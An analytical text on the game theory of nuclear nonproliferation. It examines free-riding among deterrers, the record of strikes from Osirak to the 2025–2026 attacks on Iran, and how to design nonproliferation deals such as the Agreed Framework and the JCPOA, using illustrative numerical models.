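A state that would gain from punishing a programme may still prefer that another state do it. In the earlier example of two deterrers, neither lost enough from the bomb to attack alone. Even when each would act if it were the only deterrer, each may wait for the other.

Suppose each deterrer would lose 0.3 if the suspect state got the bomb, and any one of them could reliably prevent this by punishing the state, at a loss to itself of 0.2. Each has to decide without knowing what the others will do. If all behave alike, each must be indifferent between a certain loss of 0.2 from punishing and the risk of losing 0.3 by holding back, so the chance that all the others hold back must be two in three.

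| Number of deterrers | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 18% | 54% |
| 5 | 10% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 64% |

Adding deterrers makes a response less likely. In other equilibria, one particular state always acts and the rest rely on it. The United States has often been that state, so enforcement depends heavily on how interested Washington is at the time.

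Deterrers also differ in how much they stand to lose. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the NPT had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states little interest in Iraq's. He also noted that some governments find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to join in punishing a violator. Their doubts can be sincere, as the Iraq War later showed, so outsiders can't easily tell free-riders from sceptics. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments also consider which related treaties a violator has joined, because this helps them judge whether punishment would work and how much harm the violation will do.

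Sanctions are especially hard to organise because one country acting alone is seldom enough. If the United States stops trading with a country, firms elsewhere can take over the business, and their governments have a reason to let them. According to Miller, two decades of American pressure alone did not change Iran's plans, but severe sanctions by many countries led it to accept strict limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

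During the Cold War, the two superpowers shared some of the burden. Coe, in his contribution to Saunders and colleagues, recalls his argument with Jane Vaynman that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded against the spread of nuclear weapons. If one had let its allies build the bomb, the other would have done the same, and both would have lost influence without gaining an advantage. Each therefore had a reason to restrain its own allies rather than leave the job to the other. This worked because the allies depended on their superpower, so it gave neither much influence over a state like Iran, which relied on neither after its 1979 revolution.

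## Judging whether a military strike would stop the programme

In Debs and Monteiro's basic model, an attack always destroys the programme, and the suspect state cannot try again. A real attack destroys buildings, but the government can then decide to rebuild. To judge a strike, an adviser has to ask how long it delayed the bomb, whether it made the government more determined to get one, and how much of the programme the deterrer could still monitor afterwards.

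### What a delay is worth

In the running example, a bomb that will be ready next round reduces the deterrer's payoff by 0.36. Because of discounting, each round of delay reduces that loss by a tenth. A raid that lowers the deterrer's payoff by 0.05, as in the Korean example, is worthwhile if it delays the bomb by two rounds, which saves 0.07, but not if it delays the bomb by only one, which saves 0.04. A war that lowers the payoff by 0.2 is worthwhile only if it delays the bomb by at least eight rounds.

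That calculation assumes the state was going to build a weapon. Often the deterrer only thinks this is likely, and the raid may change how likely it is.

| Chance that the state builds, without a raid | Chance that it builds, after a raid | Delay needed to justify the raid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 2 rounds |
| 60% | 80% | 6 rounds |
| 30% | 80% | 16 rounds |
| 10% | 80% | no delay is long enough |

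A raid is easy to justify against a government determined to build the bomb, but a raid on an undecided one may be justified only if it delays the bomb for longer than any raid is likely to. So most arguments about past strikes are about what the government would have done if nobody had bombed it.

The deterrer can also bomb again whenever the state rebuilds. With a raid every two rounds, it would lose 0.26 in total, which is still less than 0.36. But this assumes each raid works as well as the last, and a government that has lost a plant to bombing will probably bury or hide the next one.

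### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, before it was fuelled. Ten Iraqis and a French engineer died. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, argued that Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons, and that bombing it once it was running would have endangered the people of Baghdad.

Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid created the programme it was meant to prevent. On this account, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to make a bomb before 1981, but had no organised effort to build one. A few months after the raid, Saddam Hussein freed a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention, and Jafar took charge of secret work on enrichment. Khidir Hamza, a scientist who later defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people to 7,000 and from $400 million to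 $10 billion. His figures may be unreliable, because other claims he made about Iraqi weapons proved wrong, but the programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991 was certainly large.

Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid also achieved some of what Israel wanted by pushing Iraq onto a slower, harder route. Even so, after ten years of badly run work, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

Saddam's aims before the raid give some support to the view that it bought time. In *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), Hal Brands and David Palkki used captured Iraqi records to show that he was already talking in the late 1970s about a bomb as cover for a conventional war against Israel. With that ambition, he might well have started a weapons programme even without the raid, and he would have had a reactor to help him.

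The Osirak reactor would not have helped Saddam Hussein much. It was poorly suited to making plutonium, and diverting material would have been risky because French technicians were due to work there for years and IAEA inspectors would have visited. Brands and Palkki's evidence makes it more likely that Iraq would have tried to build a bomb, but it does not show that Iraq would have succeeded sooner.

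If Saddam was 80 per cent likely to seek a bomb even without the raid, a delay of two or three years was enough to justify it. If the chance was 30 per cent, even a delay lasting the full decade until the Gulf War was too short. Evidence from the archives now suggests a probability between the two, so it remains unclear whether the raid was justified. The raid more clearly made Iraq's programme harder for outsiders to monitor. Before it, the most worrying part of Iraq's nuclear industry was a reactor that foreigners helped to run. Afterwards, it was a set of secret plants that outsiders largely missed until 1991. Iraq never got a bomb, mainly because it invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

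### Al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria. American officials announced the following April that it had contained a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, but it had already cleared the ruins and built over the site. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles there in June 2008. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

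Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the reactor. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused because American intelligence was confident about the reactor but not about a weapons programme. Two allies can disagree like this without either misreading the evidence, because one may have less to lose from the bomb. In the running example, the deterrer attacks once it is 56 per cent sure, which is the cost of war (C) divided by the loss from the bomb (G). A more distant ally that faced the same cost of war but would lose only 0.22 from the bomb would need to be 91 per cent sure.

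Israel's 2007 raid on al-Kibar is probably the best case for a strike. No evidence has emerged that Syria tried to build another reactor. Syria had relied on a single site and on foreign help, and Israel knew where the site was. Israel also did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government to play down the raid and not retaliate. But Syria's civil war began in 2011, and Islamic State later held the area around the site, so the government had less than four years in which it was free to try again.

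### The wider record

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, uses statistics to analyse the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when the two had already fought each other, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two governments had very different foreign policies. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that states will attack despite severe consequences for themselves if they feel threatened enough.

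These findings show which states get attacked and why it is hard to learn whether attacks work. As with sanctions, there is a selection effect, because deterrers bomb the states that frighten them most, which are probably also the most determined to carry on.

There are also very few cases. Up to 2007 there were about ten campaigns, half of them against Iraq. Iran attacked it in 1980, Israel in 1981, the American-led coalition in 1991, the United States in 1993, and the United States and Britain in 1998. The other campaigns were the Allied attacks on Germany and Japan in the Second World War, Iraq's raids on Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant in the 1980s, the missiles Iraq fired towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and the strike on al-Kibar.

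Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons long before 1991. None of the other five targets is known to have acquired a bomb, but bombing is only part of the reason. Germany and Japan lost the war, and Iraq also lost a war and then spent years under the most intrusive inspections ever carried out. Iran's Bushehr plant was a power station with little connection to a weapon.

An air attack is limited by what its planners know, and the 1991 campaign against Iraq shows this most clearly. According to the US Air Force's own survey of the war, the target list contained two nuclear sites just before the bombing began. Inspectors later found more than twenty. Weeks of bombing by the world's strongest air force missed much of the programme, and inspectors on the ground then dismantled what remained.

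### The strikes of June 2025

Iran's programme in 2025 looked more like Iraq's in 1991 than Syria's in 2007. It had several plants, and Iran's own engineers knew how to rebuild them. One of the plants, Fordow, was inside a mountain. Iran told the IAEA in 2009 that it built Fordow because of threats of military attack.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. It bombed nuclear sites and missile factories and killed senior officers and nuclear scientists. The United States joined on the night of 21 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, and a ceasefire followed within days. Reuters reported that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

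Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme differ widely. CFR's *Conflict With Iran*, a chronology by an American think tank, reports that the IAEA estimated a delay of months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, put it at one to two years. The two figures may measure different things, as Iran would need years to rebuild the industry it had lost but could get a few centrifuges running much sooner. Even a few would matter if Iran still has uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

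The main unknown in any assessment of the strikes is whether Iran still has its highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency's June report on Iran, estimates that the country held 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when the attack began. That included 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. American bombs hit the complex, but nobody outside Iran has been able to check what is inside.

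In October 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran did not seem to be enriching uranium, although satellites had detected renewed movement at its nuclear sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Nuclear Chief Says Iran Isn't Actively Enriching Uranium*, 2025). By February 2026 satellite pictures also showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The vehicles might have been there to dig out Iran's uranium, seal it in or repair a road.

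### The war of 2026

The second war, which was far larger, began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The United States and Iran had been negotiating through mediators, and Grossi attended the talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, according to the IAEA's report. CFR says the trigger was Iran's refusal to end all enrichment, and does not mention any discovery of weapons work. President Trump's stated aims went well beyond the nuclear programme and included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and ending its support for armed groups abroad. He also called for a change of regime.

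The attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Nuclear sites were a smaller part of the target list. The IAEA saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant, and a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor was hit. The agency's knowledge of the programme changed little between its reports from just before the war and from June, because it had already lost sight of the sites that mattered most (Reuters, in The Algemeiner, *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*).

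Iran attacked American bases and Gulf states' oil facilities and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, causing a worldwide energy shock. The United States blockaded Iranian ports. As of October, according to CFR, a human rights group had documented 1,701 civilian deaths in Iran, and thirteen American service members had died. A deterrer considering a raid on a country like Iran must therefore allow for a war much larger than the raid itself. The fighting in June 2025 had suggested a smaller risk, since Iran's response to the American bombing was limited and the fighting ended within days.

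A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum, signed on 17 June, that was supposed to end the war and open nuclear talks. Fighting resumed about two weeks later, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated (Davenport, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). The two sides have kept exchanging strikes since, though less intensely than in the spring (ABC News, *Iran live updates*, 2026). On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement, and Iranian officials said they had plans to force an end to the blockade (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026).

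### What the inspectors lost

The strikes stopped inspections at once. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but the agreement failed, and Iran formally ended it in November after the IAEA's board passed a resolution against Iran. Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites, but the war of 2026 stopped their work again.

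An attack can deprive the deterrer of a lot of information, as the case of the Isfahan enrichment plant shows. Iran declared the plant to the agency on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel's attack began that morning. Reuters reported in November 2026 that diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, but Iran has not given its location. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that the plant had been "subjected to" attack, without saying whether it had contained any uranium.

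Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites in November 2026, and their only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr. Damage cannot explain all of this, because the agency also had no access to the ten undamaged facilities that the June report lists besides the three Bushehr units. The four Western powers said in September, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away. Iran says inspections would be incompatible with its security while threats continue. As in the games about refusing inspection, an innocent state under attack could refuse for the same reason as a guilty one.

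Inspectors could no longer see parts of Iran's programme even before the strikes. They have not seen its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The strikes ended the regular measurement of declared uranium, which was the part of the inspection system that still worked.

On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. New sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China can veto them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

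Without inspections, analysts can also infer less from a lack of evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Iran is secretly enriching, and then sees no sign of it for a year. If inspectors and spies together would have had a 90 per cent chance of detecting any secret enrichment, the estimate falls to 4 per cent. If they would have had only a 40 per cent chance, it falls to 20 per cent. Nobody has reported a hidden plant at work since June 2025, but that is much less reassuring than it would have been a few years earlier.

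### Calls for a bomb

Many Iranian public figures now openly argue for building the bomb. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Ali Khamenei, said on television in October 2025 that he should have supported building one when he was defence minister in the 1990s, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*. A growing number of clerics and officials want Iran to drop its pledge not to seek nuclear weapons, according to a New York Times article summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's political, religious leaders shift positions to support nuclear weapons*. The attackers killed Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against such weapons.

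Regional analysts told the newspaper that Khamenei had kept Iran's intentions ambiguous, hoping to deter attacks without having to build a bomb. If so, this was a version of Saddam's deterrence by doubt, and it failed against enemies who feared the weapon itself. The analyst Mohammad Ali Shabani said that Iranians "paid for a bomb they didn't have".

None of this amounts to a decision to build a bomb. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said at the end of October 2026 that leaders were debating nuclear doctrine and had made no new decision. President Masoud Pezeshkian and former president Hassan Rouhani still support a peaceful programme. Kourosh Ahmadi, a former diplomat, warned in a reformist newspaper that building a bomb would make an attack more likely.

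Iranian MPs have also called for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Iran was still a member at the beginning of December. In September the MP Hossein-Ali Haji-Deligani submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw. In November Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported a debate on leaving the treaty, and a senior MP called withdrawal a "serious national demand" on state television (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)).

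Responding to the September proposal, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, said that Iran would not leave the treaty, on instructions from more senior officials. The Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026) reported his own view that Iran should withdraw once it has a nuclear weapon, because announcing it earlier would only bring extra costs. This is the reasoning behind a sneak-out. It is one politician's opinion, not evidence of a plan, but it means that outsiders can infer little about Iran's intentions from its continued membership.

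### Two readings of the same strikes

Supporters can argue that the strikes set the programme back by years and proved that the threat was real. Critics can argue that the strikes left inspectors unable to monitor the programme and made the bomb more valuable to whoever survived. Both arguments fit the earlier models. The table, again using invented numbers, compares the cost of a secret programme with its average gain, allowing for the chance that the deterrer both detects it and acts.

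| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance that the deterrer acts on proof | Average gain | Cost | Does the state build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors present, threat doubted | 80% | 30% | 0.27 | 0.10 | yes |
| Inspectors present, threat believed | 80% | 100% | 0.07 | 0.10 | no |
| Inspectors gone, threat believed | 40% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.10 | yes |
| The same, but the programme costs more after the strikes | 40% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.25 | no |
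| The same, and the bomb is worth 0.5 instead of 0.36 | 40% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.25 | yes |

The supporters' case is strongest if Iran's leaders did not believe before June 2025 that anyone would attack. Changing that belief would then have mattered more than damaging the plants. Iran must also now replace its plants and the scientists it lost, under blockade, while its enemies watch for any sign of rebuilding. Israel evidently knew where to find those scientists, so its intelligence may still be good even though the inspectors have gone. And as far as outsiders know, Iran's government has not ordered a bomb in the seventeen months since the first strikes, despite having every reason to be angry.

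The critics' case rests on the last row. If a government expects its enemies to attack again, a bomb is worth more to it than the concessions it could extract, because the bomb might also keep its leaders alive. The February 2026 attack came two days after a round of talks, weakening any assurance that restraint would keep Iran safe. Sina Toossi, an analyst in Washington, told the New York Times that advocates of restraint now struggle to explain what Iran gained from it.

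The table assumes that the deterrer waits for proof, but in Debs and Monteiro's game it sometimes attacks on suspicion. If the bomb becomes more valuable only to the suspect state, for its own survival, the state builds as often as before but the deterrer attacks on suspicion more often. A costlier programme has the opposite effect. With a detection probability of 40 per cent, raising the state's gain from 0.36 to 0.5 raises the chance of war from 66 to 76 per cent. Further strikes on Iran would fit this pattern, but they would be weak evidence for the model because that war has many aims and the model includes only one.

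### Evidence that would settle the argument

Some discoveries would clearly favour one reading over the other.

| What outsiders might learn | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The 60 per cent uranium is still buried where it was in June 2025, and Iran has not tried to reach it | The strikes caused a long delay |
| Iran moved the uranium before the bombing or soon after it | The strikes destroyed plants but missed the most important material |
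| Iran's leaders ordered a bomb before June 2025 | The strikes hit a real weapons programme |
| They gave the order only afterwards | The strikes created the programme, as Braut-Hegghammer argues about Osirak |
| They considered a bomb and rejected it for fear of another attack | The threat worked because Israel and the United States had proved it |
| Iran tests a bomb made at a plant nobody had found | The loss of inspections outweighed the damage |

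Other events would be weaker evidence than they seem. If Iran left the treaty, it might be preparing to build a bomb, or its leaders might be using the threat to bargain for an end to the blockade. If Iran had no bomb by 2030, supporters of the strikes would claim success, but Iran might never have meant to build one. A deal that let inspectors back in would be welcome, but it would not by itself show whether fear of bombing or relief from sanctions had produced it.

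The most useful evidence is the date of an order, which governments do not publish. Historians could study Saddam's private discussions of the bomb only because the United States captured his records after invading Iraq in 2003, more than twenty years after the raid on Osirak.

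## Writing an agreement both sides would keep

Bombing can delay a programme, but the state that was bombed may still want the weapon. In an agreement, that state agrees not to build nuclear weapons in return for continuing benefits, such as trade, aid or an end to sanctions. No court will enforce the bargain, so it lasts only while each side would rather keep it than break it. That depends on how large the benefits are, how likely a secret programme is to be discovered, and how badly each side would do if the deal collapsed.

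### The price of a deal

In the appendix to *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro use the long version of their game to work out when such a deal can last. The shares and costs are the same as in the running example, but the programme's cost of 0.1 and the war's cost of 0.2 are now fractions of a single round's pie instead of the whole future's, so they matter much less. Suppose a strike disarms the state for five rounds.

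Under the deal, the deterrer gives the state slightly more than 0.2 in each round, and attacks if it finds proof of a programme. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to the game of suspicion, in which the state sometimes builds and the deterrer sometimes attacks without proof. In that game, the state averages 0.2 per round and the deterrer 0.757.

Suppose the deterrer has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a programme and gives the state 0.23. The table shows each side's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted.

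| | Keeps the deal | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect state (breaks it by building in secret) | 0.230 | 0.226 |
| Deterrer (breaks it by cutting the share back to 0.2) | 0.770 | 0.762 |

Both do better by keeping the deal. Without the extra 0.03, the state would get only 0.2 by complying, so it would build.

The smallest concession that stops the state from building is

[(1 − p)G − 0.1k] / [p + 0.9(1 − p)]

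The largest payment the deterrer will keep making is 0.9 times its average loss per round in the game of suspicion. This is 0.038 if a strike disarms the state for five rounds and 0.095 if it does so for only one.

| Detection probability | Smallest concession | Deal possible if a strike disarms for five rounds? | Deal possible if it disarms for one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.219 | no | no |
| 72% | 0.093 | no | yes |
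| 80% | 0.063 | no | yes |
| 87% | 0.037 | yes | yes |
| 90% | 0.026 | yes | yes |
| 98% | none | not needed | not needed |

When the chance of detection is above about 97 per cent, the threat of attack is enough to secure compliance without any concession. Below that, better detection reduces the concession needed. At 90 per cent, the deterrer can secure compliance by conceding less than 3 per cent of the total at stake, but at 40 per cent it would have to more than double the state's share. A deterrer that has lost its inspectors may therefore be unwilling to concede enough to secure compliance until they return.

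### Why effective strikes make deals harder

A deal requires 72 per cent detection if strikes disarm the state for only one round, about 87 per cent if they disarm it for five, and 92 per cent if they disarm it for ever. The deterrer will not pay much more for peace than it would lose by fighting, and it loses less when each strike disarms the state for longer. A war destroys 0.2, which averages 0.105 per round if the deterrer has to fight every other round, but only 0.043 if each war brings five quiet rounds.

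Patience does not necessarily help either. Suppose both sides care more about the future, with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9. If detection is 90 per cent likely and a strike disarms the state for five rounds, the state now needs a concession of at least 0.039, because the programme's one-off cost matters less to it. The deterrer will concede at most 0.034, so no concession is acceptable to both.

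### Deals without a threat of war

William Spaniel's book *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019) argues that deals can last even where the deterrer would never attack. In the earlier example of a deterrer facing a permanently high cost of war, the suspect state would get 0.46 and the deterrer 0.44 if the state built the bomb. Both therefore prefer any permanent split that gives the state between 0.46 and 0.56, a range as wide as the 0.1 cost of the programme they avoid. An equal split holds even if the state could build without anyone noticing. Building would give it 0.5 for one round and 0.6 afterwards, which averages 0.49 once the programme's cost is subtracted, less than the 0.5 it gets by keeping the deal.

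However, this kind of deal requires the deterrer to concede nearly as much as it would to a nuclear power, which is far more than it would concede in a deal backed by a believable threat of force.

Bas and Coe are less hopeful in *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018). They find that a deal is possible only if there would otherwise be costly conflict. They probably disagree with Spaniel because of how they treat the cost of the programme. In their earlier model, building costs the state nothing directly, so without a war or sanctions to avoid, the two sides have no saving to share. Spaniel's argument is stronger if a programme is expensive, as Iraq's was.

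### Early deals and late ones

Bas and Coe also find that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when the deterrer believes it is near success, and less likely in between. A late deal is backed by the threat of immediate war rather than by sanctions alone, but it must be more generous. A state that expects a generous late offer will therefore turn down an early one.

A simplified example shows how expecting a late deal can block an early one. Suppose an early deal would give the state 0.25 of every pie and a late deal 0.3. The table shows the state's average payoff, allowing for the programme's cost, if it refuses the early deal and keeps building until the late one arrives.

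| Time until the late deal | No sanctions | Sanctions cut its share to 0.1 meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| One round | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Under sanctions, the state does better to take the early deal if the late one is three rounds away, but to hold out if it is one round away. In the second case, the deterrer may see no reason to offer more until the bomb is close enough to make war the alternative. This comparison leaves out the risk that the deterrer attacks instead of offering a deal, which would make the early offer more attractive.

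A deterrer does better if the state believes that no generous late offer will come, but once the programme is nearly finished, the deterrer may prefer such an offer to war.

### Paying states that may not want the bomb

A deterrer may also end up paying a state that has nothing to give up. Benson and Wen (2010) show this in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, using a game much like the no-inspections game in their later paper. They call states that badly want the weapon "motivated" and the rest "normal".

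Suppose half of all states are motivated, and a motivated state would give up its weapon for 0.2. The deterrer loses 0.6 if it leaves a motivated state armed, 0.3 if it attacks an armed state and 0.1 if it attacks an unarmed one. A state loses 0.1 by building a weapon, and having the weapon is worth 0.5 if there is a war. In one equilibrium, 80 per cent of motivated states and 20 per cent of normal ones arm, while the deterrer offers 0.2 in 80 per cent of disputes and attacks in the rest.

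Out of 100 disputes, the deterrer pays in 80. In 32 of these, the payment removes a weapon from a motivated state. In 8, it removes a weapon that did not threaten the deterrer, and in 40 the state has no weapon. Paying is still reasonable because the deterrer loses 0.2 each time, the same as it would lose on average by attacking and less than the 0.24 it would lose by doing nothing.

The payments depend on the state being unsure that it will get them. If it were sure, it would save the expense of building, and the deterrer would then have no reason to pay. The deterrer also stops offering payments if a motivated state values its weapon at more than 0.3, because it then loses less by attacking than by paying.

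Benson and Wen use this to explain why the United States offered North Korea reactors and oil in the 1990s but apparently offered India nothing. In their account, India wanted the bomb too much to give it up for any payment the United States could afford, and an Indian bomb worried Washington less than a North Korean one. This is more convincing for India than for North Korea, which took the payments and tested a bomb anyway in 2006. Either North Korea wanted the weapon more than American officials thought, or it stopped believing it would be paid.

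### Inspections that reveal targets

Every deal in Debs and Monteiro's game needs good detection, but a state may have a legitimate reason to refuse monitoring. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state. They find this problem in cases as different as Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War and the rivalry between the superpowers. For example, the information that verifies an agreement can also reveal targets, according to a Belfer Center seminar with Vaynman.

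In the long game, better target information makes a war less harmful to the deterrer, so it will give up less to avoid one. Suppose, as before, that a strike disarms the target for five rounds.

| Inspections | Detection probability | Cost of war | Smallest concession | Most the deterrer will pay | Deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 87% | 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.038 | yes |
| Wider, revealing targets | 90% | 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.019 | no |
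| Wider still, revealing the same targets | 95% | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.019 | yes |

Wider inspections can therefore ruin a deal or rescue it, depending on how much they reveal about compliance and how much about potential targets. Negotiators can try to separate the two, for example by monitoring the production of centrifuge parts rather than the layout of military bases. But when a country fears air raids, the location of its uranium stock is both the most important fact for inspectors to verify and the most useful one for an attacker to know.

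### A promise that outlasts a government

In the model, the same deterrer stays in charge for ever. Real governments change, and a new one may think the deal was a mistake.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in each round that a new government will abandon the deal. With detection at 90 per cent and a five-round strike, the smallest concession that keeps the state honest nearly doubles, from 0.026 to 0.050, because the state expects to receive it for a shorter time. The largest concession the deterrer will offer falls from 0.038 to 0.035, because a deal that may soon collapse is also worth less to the deterrer. A deal is then possible only if detection improves to about 92 per cent.

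Bell et al. argue that American offers used to be credible partly because both main parties supported the policy behind them, so deals survived elections. The two most important American nuclear deals with adversaries lacked that support and failed after the other party took office.

### The Agreed Framework of 1994

North Korea agreed in October 1994 to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until they were running. It also promised better relations and a formal assurance that it would not attack North Korea with nuclear weapons. North Korea would dismantle its old plants only as the new reactors neared completion, and the agreement put off a full accounting of its past plutonium production.

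The freeze held at Yongbyon for eight years, and the fuel that had caused the crisis stayed in storage under seal. Outside Yongbyon, however, North Korea was acquiring equipment to enrich uranium. In October 2002 American officials said a North Korean diplomat had admitted to an enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped supplying oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel.

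Each side says the other broke the agreement. The United States argues that North Korea's secret enrichment programme defeated the purpose of the deal, even if inspectors found nothing wrong at Yongbyon. North Korea argues that the United States never delivered what it promised. The reactors were due in 2003, but builders poured the first concrete only in August 2002. Oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it, and Washington did not lift most trade restrictions until 2000.

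Both incentives failed, and each failure fits the model. Detection was nearly certain at the declared site but poor elsewhere, so North Korea could collect the benefits and keep a secret option to build weapons. Slow deliveries made those benefits look unreliable, which gave it a reason to want that option. It is hard to tell whether the slow deliveries or the secret programme came first, because evidence of enrichment in the 1990s is incomplete. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf later wrote that the engineer A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with nearly two dozen centrifuges, enough to study the technology but far too few to make a bomb. North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a large enrichment plant in 2010, so it was certainly pursuing enrichment by then.

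Ending the deal also made it easier for North Korea to build a bomb. Whatever the country was doing with centrifuges in 2002, its quickest route was the sealed plutonium, which became available when the freeze collapsed.

### Libya

In December 2003 Muammar Qaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Two months earlier, the two governments had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. After the announcement, inspectors and officials from both countries removed the most important nuclear equipment, much of which Libya had never unpacked. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

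Libya kept its nuclear promise, and the other side largely kept its economic promises to Libya. In 2011 an uprising began, Qaddafi's forces advanced on Benghazi, and the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO's air campaign helped the rebels win, and they killed Qaddafi that October.

Western governments say that they intervened to prevent a massacre and that the nuclear deal had nothing to do with it. North Korea says that the deal was a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. That claim is weak, since nobody in 2003 could have planned for the uprising. But even without a trick, a government deciding whether to disarm has reason to be wary, because NATO would have thought much harder about bombing a nuclear-armed Libya.

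The assurance failed in that giving up the programme did not keep Qaddafi safe, although Britain and the United States had never promised to protect him from a rebellion. The speed of disarmament may have added to the problem. In Spaniel's deals, the deterrer keeps making concessions because the state could still build a weapon. No design gives both sides full security. A state that ships its equipment abroad loses its leverage and has to rely on the other side's goodwill. North Korea's 1994 freeze was reversible, which preserved its bargaining power but left the deterrer exposed to a restart.

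### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran's deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was much more detailed.

| | What Iran accepted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | no more than 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | no more than 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | about 5,000 older machines, all at Natanz | 10 years |
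| Fordow | no enrichment | 15 years |
| Arak reactor | a new design producing far less plutonium | permanent |
| Centrifuge production | continuous IAEA monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium mines and mills | continuous IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to follow a procedure that could settle disputes over access to a suspicious site within 24 days. Monitoring the supply of uranium and centrifuges made a secret plant harder to equip, so it raised the chance of detection without giving inspectors free access to every military base. In return, the other parties lifted their nuclear-related sanctions. If any of them complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to protect Iran.

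The deal also let Iran deny that it had ever wanted a bomb. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. Iran rejected this conclusion, and the deal still went ahead. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that states caught cheating are more likely to return to compliance if they can deny having cheated, because this spares them humiliation at home.

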